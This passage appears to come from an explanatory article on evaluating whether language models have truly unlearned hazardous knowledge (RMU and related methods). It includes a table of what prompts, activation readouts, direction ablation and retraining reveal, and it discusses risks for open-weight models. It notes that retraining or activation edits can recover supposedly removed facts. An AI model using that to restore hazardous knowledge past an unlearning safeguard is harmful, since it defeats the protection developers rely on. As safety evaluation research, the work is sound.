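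Something similar could happen in RMU if the hazardous knowledge interferes with the text the developer wants to preserve. Samanta and colleagues studied a very small network whose features are known inputs, and they caution that their results don't establish that unlearning in language models follows the same dynamics.

### What each result supports

The table shows what a researcher can conclude about an unlearned model from each kind of evidence.

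| Test | If the test finds the knowledge | If the test finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts | The model still has the facts and can state them without retraining | These prompts failed, but others might work |
| Lie-detector readout | The activations distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones | The activations don't show the answer in these runs, though the weights may still hold it |
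| Ablating a direction | The facts were suppressed, if the answers are right and the edit didn't supply them | The facts may depend on other directions, or the edit may have damaged the model |
| Scatter of activations | The model still treats the subject much as it treats known ones | The subject's representation has broken up, but some methods may still recover facts |
| Retraining on independent facts | The facts were still in the weights | The facts may be gone, or the model may hide each one separately |

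How much evidence of unlearning a developer needs depends on who can use the model and how. Li and colleagues designed their method mainly for companies that keep the weights private and apply unlearning before serving the model. For them, thorough tests with prompts address the main risk, and the facts may not need to be gone from the weights. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can change the activations or retrain the model, so it is not enough that prompts and a readout fail to reveal the facts.
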